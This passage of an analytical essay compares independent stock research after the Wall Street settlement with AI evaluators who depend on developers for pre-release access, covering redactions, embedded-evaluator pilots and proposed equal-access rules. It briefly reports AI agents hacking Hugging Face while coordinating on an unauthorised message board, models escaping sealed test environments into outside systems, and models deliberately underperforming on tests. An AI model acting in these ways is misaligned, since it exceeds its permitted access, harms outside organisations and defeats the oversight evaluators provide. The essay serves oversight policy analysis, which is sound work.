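| The broker recommends a share | Notice that free independent research is available, if it is |
| The bank confirms the resulting trade | The bank's own rating and an independent one, where they exist |
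| The bank sends a regular account statement | The same ratings for each share the customer holds and the bank covers |
| The customer reads the bank's reports or website | A notice explaining how to get the independent research |

A broker recommending a share had to tell the customer that independent research existed, but did not have to disclose a "sell" rating in it. Unless the customer asked for the report or looked it up, she might first see that rating on the confirmation, after she had bought the share. A customer who chose a share without a broker's recommendation did not get the spoken notice.

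The independent reports were as easy to obtain as the bank's own, because the bank had to distribute both by equivalent means. But the broker could also argue for the bank's view in conversation, and nobody did the same for the independent research.

It is unclear how many customers read the reports. The consultants had to tell regulators every year which suppliers they chose, what research they bought and what it cost. They did not have to report how many people used it, although use was one of the criteria for choosing suppliers.

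### The suppliers' boom and decline

In May 2003, AP's *WALL STREET Settlement focuses on information* reported that research firms were preparing for a windfall, and named Morningstar, Value Line and Standard & Poor's among the established independents. Many analysts whose pay had fallen after the settlement soon left the banks to start competing firms. An industry analyst quoted by Posner compared it to a gold rush.

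Morningstar supplied research to six of the banks until the requirement ended in July 2009. Its revenue from research on shares fell by $9.4 million that year, according to its *2009 Annual Report*. The company could absorb the loss, which was about 2% of its total revenue in 2008, but a small firm that had built its business around the programme would have found that harder.

Time reported that some suppliers had already started to move away from research for private investors. Mark Fichtel, one of the consultants who had chosen the suppliers, told the magazine that competition was also growing, because analysts who had lost their Wall Street jobs could easily set up on their own.

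*Unbiased stock info may get scarcer* (Scott, 2009) reported that two of the largest brokers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley Smith Barney, said they would keep offering independent research voluntarily. Michael Mayhew, who tracked the research industry, worried that banks' own research might become more biased without independent research to compare it with. There is little evidence on whether it did. Corwin and colleagues found that the sanctioned banks' bias towards clients had disappeared by the end of 2009, but their data end only five months after the programme did.

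Independent firms' share of the commissions that American institutions paid for research was falling at the same time, from 18% in 2008 to 11% in 2009, according to a Greenwich Associates survey reported by Investment Executive. That share had grown for several years after the settlement, then levelled off in 2007–08. The end of the programme can't directly explain the fall, because the survey measured what institutions chose to pay.

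Posner cites an estimate by Integrity Research that spending on independent research would be 24% lower by 2012 than in 2008. The settlement money, about $90 million a year, was too small to account for most of that fall. Integrity put North American spending on independent research at $1.8 billion in 2010. If spending was similar in 2008, a 24% fall would be about $430 million, and the lost settlement money would explain roughly a fifth of it. The true share may be higher, because the $1.8 billion includes "expert networks", which introduce fund managers to industry specialists and often produce no research of their own.

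### Better "buys" and worse "sells"

The case for the programme depended on independent research being better than the banks' own, or at least wrong in different ways. *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) measured the returns on each group's recommendations from January 1996 to June 2003, after adjusting for what the shares would normally have earned.

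| Recommendation | Which group did better | Daily gap | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | Independent firms | 0.031 percentage points | almost 8 points |
| "Hold" and "sell" | Investment banks | 0.018 percentage points | 4.5 points |

The gap in "buy" recommendations was wider after the Nasdaq market peaked on 10 March 2000, and was especially wide for companies that had recently sold shares. Barber and colleagues concluded that banks had been reluctant to downgrade shares whose prospects were worsening. This reluctance explains both rows of the table. If a bank's analyst keeps a declining company at "buy" for too long, her "buy" list will do badly, and when she finally writes "hold", the case for the downgrade will usually be strong.

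Independent firms may also have preferred kinds of shares that happened to hold up better in the crash, and the usual adjustments for risk don't fully remove such differences. But a general preference would not obviously explain why the gap was so much larger for companies that had just raised money, where banks had the most to lose by downgrading.

The results on "hold" and "sell" suggest that independence doesn't guarantee good advice. CXO Advisory, a site that summarises research for investors, describes a similar problem in another comparison. Independent analysts did better than conflicted ones on "strong buy", "buy" and "hold", but the shares they rated "sell" went on to beat the market and did better than those in any other category.

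Both studies compare independent firms in general with banks, so they don't measure the quality of the reports the consultants bought. Barber and colleagues' data end more than a year before customers received any of those reports. By the time they did, the sanctioned banks had stopped paying analysts for deals, which had probably reduced the independents' advantage on "buy" ratings. Barber cautioned, in UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*, that the study covered a short period and that the difference might not persist under new rules.

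A better test of the programme would compare the bank's and the independent ratings of the same share on the same date. The banks had to keep online lists of both from the previous twelve months, so the data existed.

### What independence could not supply

The settlement made banks pay for research by firms that had no banking fees to protect, but it did nothing to get those firms access to company executives. Independent firms usually couldn't match the corporate access that banks sold. One fund manager told Heaney that the firm's London teams held more than 5,000 meetings with companies in 2010.

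An independent analyst who wants to speak to management has the same reason as any other analyst to avoid offending it. The programme did not remove this pressure, because the terms bound banks and not the companies that analysts covered.

Independent firms also had to persuade people to read them. One told Heaney that the first hurdle was getting out of the junk-mail folder, since nobody ever says "I wish there was more research". Well-known analysts who left a bank could bring their readers with them, but an unknown firm could not gain a reputation just by being independent.

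### Bad design or weak demand?

The five-year limit was a design flaw because the programme had no plan for who would pay for further research after July 2009. Readers had received the reports free, so suppliers had no subscription income from them to replace the banks' payments. A permanent requirement would have maintained the funding, though it would not have made anyone read the reports.

The timing of the ratings was probably another flaw, because customers could receive them after deciding to trade. A bank could easily have tested this by telling some customers, chosen at random, the independent analyst's rating before they placed an order, and telling the rest only on the confirmation. If the first group had asked for more reports or bought fewer of the shares that independent analysts rated poorly, this would have shown that the timing was at fault. If both groups had behaved alike,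 it would have shown that private investors had little interest in a second opinion and that earlier delivery would not have helped much.

Among institutions, the problem was weaker demand. They already knew how to buy independent research without the programme, but they cut its share of their commissions during the financial crisis. Demand also depends on how institutions are allowed to pay. Little settlement money reached Europe, and Britain regulated how managers paid for research instead. From 2006, its rules let fund managers spend trading commissions only on execution and research, and made them tell clients how they had spent the money. Managers could trade through one broker and direct the research part of the commission to another firm.

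One large fund manager told Heaney that before this arrangement its top ten brokers handled 70% of its trading and supplied 70% of its research. Afterwards they handled 80% of its trading but supplied only 60% of its research. Across Europe, independent firms' share of fund managers' votes in an annual survey rose only slightly, from 2% in 2008 to 3% in 2010, while their share of commissions in America was falling. The votes do not measure how much fund managers paid these firms.

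Heaney advised against subsidies or a guaranteed market share for independent firms because either could lower the quality of the research. The European independents' trade association, which had no obvious interest in that conclusion, had commissioned his report. He preferred stricter enforcement of the British rules, which would have stopped banks from collecting research commissions for arranging meetings with executives. But those rules applied to fund managers, who already had money to spend on research, so enforcing them would not have given private investors a second opinion.

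## AI evaluators who depend on developers for early access

An independent stock analyst whom executives ignore can still read a company's published accounts. An AI evaluator has much less to work with before a model's release, because only the developer has the model. Evaluators therefore test unreleased models by invitation, on terms the developer has agreed to.

### What developers allow

Two of the best-known evaluators are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Governments also run testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These are publicly funded, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary, so they need OpenAI's consent.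 Outsiders can't always tell who has tested a model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer preferred not to name the organisations it had used.

Evaluators get varying amounts of time with a model before its release. METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before release, along with some technical background and some of the company's own test results. It received GPT-5 four weeks before release.

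OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes other access the company offered to testers of GPT-5. Groups testing for hacking and biological risks could use versions with and without safeguards, and several groups could read the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading this reasoning can show that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, which may not be clear from its answers alone.

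OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, and some decline it. The company says payment never depends on the results.

Evaluators who test OpenAI's models sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says this is to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy, but the contract clause it published requires written approval without limiting the grounds for refusal. The contract also treats an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, including those of early versions that are never released. An evaluator who tests an early version may therefore need permission to publish the results even after the final version is released.

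Some evaluators tell readers about these conditions. METR made 17 recommendations when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b, and it disclosed in a note at the top of the published review that its agreement required OpenAI's approval of the text (METR, 2025). After METR's report on GPT-5, Sato, who worked on it, listed the redactions in an online comment: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said that none had affected the conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but they know what kind of material is missing.

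In May 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four developers let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement. Each company received a private report and could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public one.

### Disputes over funding, private tests and deadlines

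In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The next month Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set held back for checking. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

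The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed, so the gap between the two scores does not show that OpenAI broke its promise. But the case does show that a funder can gain both early access to a test and a say in when the public learns of the funding.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. It found that Meta privately tested 27 variants in the months before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 variants were equally good, and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

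The site's operators replied that any developer could test models before release, and that it made no sense to list models the public could not use. Later votes on the released model should also gradually reduce the effect of a lucky start. But developers with more variants to submit still get more chances at a high score by luck, even if the site treats all developers alike.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. METR's access times do not show a steady decline, since it had longer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. But the four weeks it had with GPT-5 may still be too short if that model can do longer and more varied tasks.

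Outside testing can also stop altogether. In 2026 Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, misconfigured an environment that should have been cut off from the internet, and OpenAI models got online. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also left supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

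Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations that summer and later resumed them. It had an obvious safety reason, and a halt to a whole class of tests is poor evidence that a developer is punishing a critic. The halt does show how completely evaluators depend on the developer, which can end their work for good or bad reasons.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while coordinating on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident from inside OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to a passage quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face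 incident*.

The researchers initially had two days, which grew to six over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. There was too much material to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Greenblatt later described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident. More time might have improved the report as much as more documents.

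OpenAI redacted some non-public information, and the researchers said they had noted any missing information that was important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Stock analysts rarely admit this kind of influence. The disclosure is direct evidence that dependence on access can influence an evaluator's text. It doesn't show how much the text changed, and the researchers stood by their findings. They were also concerned about outside investigations in general, which is a more public-spirited motive than keeping their own access.

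### From a pledge to pilots

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work within the company, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's principles for embedded evaluations, which included time for the company to fix problems before an evaluator published them.

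Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and was also working with SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. An evaluator with that much other business with the developer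 is more like an analyst at an investment bank than one at a small research firm.

METR's most substantial published work at Anthropic so far came from an earlier arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October, METR used internal data and interviews with staff to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

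Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that the project was separate from the September pledge, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has kept that pledge.

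METR did disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it took a less favourable view than Anthropic of whether those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that they already had.

OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*) and on the terms the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

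| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with access to selected models and training records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run, access and resources |
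| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Both are allowed to tell readers how such limits affected their conclusions. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

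Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, was harsher about the company's control over the terms in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors but argued that they fell well short of Altman's promise.

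Staff may also be nervous about talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

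By early December, Apollo was complaining in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The pilots are too recent to judge by their findings. But Apollo criticised OpenAI while it still needed the company's cooperation, which counts against the idea that evaluators who depend on access always keep quiet.

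### How close is the parallel with analysts?

Evaluators depend on access more than analysts do. An analyst out of favour with management can still publish forecasts, and Ke and Yu's data suggest that these will be only slightly less accurate. An evaluator without access can't test an unreleased model at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing the finished version is too late, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development.

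Lim's argument about accuracy partly applies to AI evaluators. If a slightly milder report persuades a developer to share more next time, the next report may be better informed, so an evaluator who cares only about informing the public might soften the first one. But readers can't correct for a softened paragraph the way they can subtract a known bias from an earnings forecast. A developer's wishes are also less predictable than a finance director's. The developer may want high scores for programming, which help sell the model, and low scores for hacking.

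Payment is more direct in AI than in stock research because a developer can pay its evaluator. Some evaluators refuse the money, as METR did for the Hugging Face investigation and Transluce did for its pilot, whereas few analysts could work without commissions or banking revenue. But nonprofit evaluators still depend on donors, who may prefer to fund groups that developers give access to. Access would then be financially valuable even to an evaluator that takes no money from developers, as it is to an analyst whose clients want meetings with company management.

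Having few rivals gives established AI evaluators some bargaining power. A large company that ignores one critical analyst can talk to many others, while OpenAI chose just four assessors for its pilots. If a developer excluded METR, outsiders would notice and might doubt a less familiar replacement's reports. New evaluators have less bargaining power, and Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish but reserves the right to approve reports by newcomers. But the small number of evaluators also leaves readers without the dozen or so competing opinions they could compare on a large company's shares.

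AI evaluators' findings are often harder to check than analysts' forecasts. A company's actual earnings reveal the error in a forecast within about a year. After a model's release, anybody with enough money and skill can repeat a test of its abilities within days, as Epoch did with o3. But the public version may differ from the one the evaluator saw, and nobody outside the developer can repeat a study of internal training data. A claim that a catastrophe is unlikely is even harder to check, because most evaluators would have expected a year without one anyway.

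Developers also have more formal control over the text than companies had over analysts' reports. When analysts at CSFB showed companies their draft ratings, US regulators treated this as a sign of improper influence, but AI evaluators often accept review of their drafts as a condition of access. Developers have a better reason to review drafts, because an evaluation can contain instructions for misuse or details that would help a rival build a better model. But a developer's trade secrets may also be the best evidence that its model is dangerous.

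### Testing for leniency

No well-known study has tested whether evaluators who depend on developers for access are more lenient than others. The cases above don't settle the question, because they include both a softened report and open criticism of a host. The studies of analysts suggest how to test it.

A researcher could start with models that one evaluator tested before release and another tested only afterwards, and compare their conclusions about the same ability. This is the comparison between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. It has an obvious weakness, because the first evaluator may reach a milder conclusion from better information. The researcher should therefore separate the measurements from the words, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar separated analysts' forecasts from their ratings:

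1. Remove the names of the evaluator, the developer and the model from each report.
2. Give one panel of experts only the methods and numerical results, and ask how worrying they are on a scale from 1 to 5.
3. Give a second panel only the report's written summary, and ask how worrying it sounds on the same scale.
4. Subtract the second score from the first. A positive difference means that the summary sounds milder than the results.
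5. Compare the average difference for evaluators who had pre-release access with the average for those who did not.

If the results rate a 4 and the summary rates a 3, the report's leniency is 1 point. A naturally cautious evaluator would score above zero for every developer, so it is best to compare the same evaluator's reports on developers that give it access with its reports on those that don't. Heavily redacted reports would need to be analyzed separately, since the first panel could not see all the evidence.

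The small number of reports is a serious problem. Suppose there are 30 in each group and the leniency scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 0.26 points. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, the true gap usually has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.72 points here. Detecting a gap of half a point, about the largest that Lin and McNichols found in analysts' ratings, would take about 63 reports in each group. A null result from 60 reports in total would therefore be weak evidence that the two groups are equally lenient.

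Changes in access terms could provide another test. If one developer gave up its right to approve reports, a researcher could compare how much evaluators' leniency changed towards that developer and towards developers that kept the right, as Corwin and colleagues compared sanctioned banks with other banks. The comparison would be valid only if the terms changed for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the new models were.

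Another question is whether developers punish criticism by restricting access. Chen and Matsumoto had to infer lost access from analysts' less accurate forecasts. AI researchers could measure it directly if evaluators published how many days they had, which models and documents they asked for, and which requests the developer refused. Transluce has promised to report its requests and OpenAI's answers. If many evaluators published such records, researchers could check whether developers refused requests more often after an unfavourable report.

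An experiment would avoid the problem of developers choosing evaluators they already like. Researchers would ask professional evaluators to summarise the same invented test results, and would tell a random half that the developer would read their summaries before deciding whom to invite next time. If that half wrote milder summaries, the prospect of access would be the cause. A similar experiment on stock analysts was unsound, and the journal had to retract it.

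## What an equal-access rule for AI evaluators would have to say

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can usually leave that evaluator out of its next round of pre-release tests. Regulation FD, which stops companies from giving important news only to the analysts they like, is a partial model for a rule against this. Its definitions and deadlines carry over to AI fairly well, but a direct copy would exempt most pre-release tests and leave developers free to exclude their critics.

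### Regulation FD, part by part

| | Regulation FD | A rule for AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies with securities registered with the SEC, and the people who speak for them | Developers of the most capable models, and the staff who deal with evaluators |
| Who the recipients are | Brokers, investment advisers, funds and shareholders likely to trade | Evaluators who meet a published standard |
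| What the rule covers | Material non-public information | Versions of the model, internal records, interviews and computing power |
| When | At the same time as the public, or promptly after a mistake | The same start date and the same number of days for each evaluator |

Anyone can look up whether a company has registered securities, but an AI rule would need a threshold to determine which companies it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, suggests one as an illustration. It would cover companies that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. This threshold would move as the field advanced, so a regulator would have to publish a list of covered companies.

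The definition of an evaluator matters more than the definition of an analyst does under Regulation FD, because each additional evaluator takes up staff time and adds to the security risk, while a press release costs a company the same however many people read it. Existing legal definitions may be too narrow. California's new law on AI auditors covers universities and nonprofits, but only when they check a system's compliance with state law for someone else. A nonprofit that tests a model's hacking ability on its own initiative might not qualify.

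The AI equivalent of material information could be anything a competent evaluator would probably need to reach a sound conclusion about a risk. Someone testing for hacking ability needs a version of the model without safeguards, while someone studying how the company makes safety decisions needs meeting notes and interviews. Because these needs vary with the risk, equal access would have to mean the same access for everyone studying the same risk.

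The rule could also use Regulation FD's deadlines. If the developer changed the model during the tests, every evaluator should get the new version on the same day. If an engineer accidentally told one evaluator about a known flaw, the developer could have 24 hours to tell the others.

A company can correct a selective disclosure by publishing the information, but a developer can't make an unreleased model public without releasing it. An AI rule could therefore only require equal treatment within a limited group of evaluators, and the public would have to rely on that group's reports.

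### Two parts that would not work

Regulation FD's exemption for people who agree to keep information confidential rarely matters for sell-side analysts, but AI evaluators routinely sign such agreements before they test a model. If an AI rule kept the exemption, a developer could give one evaluator everything and another almost nothing without breaking the rule.

The rule would instead have to make developers offer every evaluator the same confidentiality terms. It would also have to limit those terms, or a developer could give a critic access on condition that the developer approved the critic's conclusions. Legislators could adapt wording from California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, to cover what developers remove from evaluators' reports. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), state-approved auditors may redact their own annual reports only for specified reasons, such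 as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The other problem is that Regulation FD doesn't require a company to talk to anyone. A developer that refused every evaluator would treat them all equally, but nobody outside the company would test the model before release. An AI rule would therefore need to guarantee a minimum level of access as well as equal treatment.

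### What existing rules require

| Rule | Status | Must developers admit outsiders? | Who chooses them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 for developers of general-purpose models | Yes, if the European Commission demands access | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Yes, with exceptions, if they have signed it | The developer |
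| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026, with audits from 2028 | Yes, one auditor a year | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026, with criteria due by January 2028 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026, with compulsory registration of auditors from January 2029 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Yes, as a promise | The developer |

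The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but lets them do the testing themselves. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and may request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 gives no right of access to evaluators the Commission has not appointed.

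Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find suitable evaluators. They also agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access after release, to publish the criteria for selecting them, and not to retaliate legally or technically against them for their tests or findings. The evaluators must, among other conditions, follow the developer's policy on reporting vulnerabilities.

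Of these rules, this promise comes closest to a ban on punishing critics. But it appears among the commitments on released models, and it is unclear whether failing to invite a critic to test the next model counts as retaliation.

Illinois has gone further than other American states by requiring audits. Under SB 315, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results.

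These protections are useful, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can presumably hire another one the following year. The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law, not how dangerous an unreleased model is. DLA Piper (2026) also points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Developers must at least disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

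California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as the first framework of its kind in the country. The law creates state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, but expressly does not require developers to hire one. A developer may still want an audit, because a court may consider it if someone sues over harm its system caused.

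AB 1405 requires auditors who check AI systems' compliance with state law to register from 1 January 2029. The text published by CalMatters bars individual auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. Their reports must describe any material gaps in their access, which readers would need to know about to judge a favourable conclusion. But the law requires auditors to give the report to the company, not to the public.

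The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories promised to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could keep this promise by working with a single evaluator of its choice. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common auditor or a standard testing method.

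Congress may eventually add federal requirements. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", as one example of legislators considering independent audits.

### A developer drops its critic

Suppose four evaluators (A, B, C and D) tested a developer's last model, and D reported that users could easily get around the model's safeguards against hacking. Before releasing its next model, the developer lets A, B and C test it for ten days but tells D there is no room for a fourth evaluator.

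A direct copy of Regulation FD would not help D. The other three have signed confidentiality agreements, so the developer may tell them whatever it likes, and it has no duty to admit D. The American laws and the accord would not help either, because none of them requires a developer to admit more than one outsider. If the developer has signed the EU code, D could complain of retaliation, but the developer could answer that it chose the three best candidates.

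D's exclusion also affects the others, who have now seen what criticism can cost. The main alternatives would change the situation as follows:

| Alternative | What happens to D | Effect on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Access for every accredited evaluator | D tests the model for ten days | They can criticise the developer and keep their access |
| Assignment by a third party | D has the same chance as any other qualified evaluator | Pleasing the developer does not improve their chances |
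| Ban on withdrawing access after criticism | D gets in if it can show why the developer dropped it | They have some protection, depending on the standard of proof |
| Legal protection for unsolicited testing | D can test the public version after release | They still depend on the developer for early access |
| Access only for government bodies | D stays out | They lose their access too |

Accreditation would protect D best, as long as the accrediting body were independent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and specialities, but they do not argue that developers should admit everyone who qualifies. If accreditation decided who got access, the developer would have a reason to attack D's accreditation. Under SB 813, California must consider conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence when it draws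 up procedures for suspending approved auditors. A company could easily make that complaint about a harsh critic.

If a third party chose the evaluators, the developer could not reward friendly ones with an invitation. Suppose ten accredited evaluators are qualified to test for hacking, and an outside body draws three of them at random for each release. D would have a 30% chance of being drawn each time, whatever it had written, and a 76% chance of testing at least one of the next four models. The draw would also let researchers compare evaluators fairly, because developers would no longer choose those they already liked.

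*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for models already open to the public. Universities, nonprofits or a US government programme that shares computing resources would decide which researchers got protected access. The University of Michigan has played this role for research on Meta's social-media data. Longpre and colleagues warn that this arrangement has severe limits if the company picks the partners, since the company could leave out the more critical ones.

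A ban on withdrawing access because of criticism would address D's complaint directly, but D would have to prove that criticism was the reason. If the developer dropped one of the four evaluators at random before each release, it would drop D a quarter of the time, so a single exclusion proves little. Three exclusions in a row would be stronger evidence, since the chance of that is only 1 in 64, but by then the developer would have released three models. The rule should require the developer to justify an exclusion, and somebody would have to settle any dispute before the ten days began. Brundage and colleagues recommend quick, independent mediation of disagreements about access.

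Testers don't need a developer's invitation to test a model, but they can still lose their accounts for doing so. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who acted in good faith, reported flaws promptly and kept them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. OpenAI widened its existing protection after reading a draft of the proposal.

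That protection would let D check after release whether the developer had fixed the safeguards. D would still have no access to the version without safeguards and no chance to warn the public before release. The proposal is also based partly on informal discussions among researchers, some of whom had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get access. That impression is a reason to investigate favouritism, but it does not show how common favouritism is.

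Some governments already get early access. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government has staff with security clearances and does not depend on the developer for money, but because the order is voluntary, it gets access only if the developer agrees.

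Officials may also want a national industry to succeed, and outsiders cannot check results that the government keeps secret. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the White House to publish the framework supporting the order. Government testing is a useful addition, but it would not replace the public criticism that the developer avoided by dropping D.

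### A possible rule

The most promising combination is a guaranteed minimum of access with evaluators chosen by an outside body. The rule could require the following, with the numbers taken from the example:

1. Each developer on a regulator's list admits at least three accredited evaluators for at least ten days before it releases a major new model.
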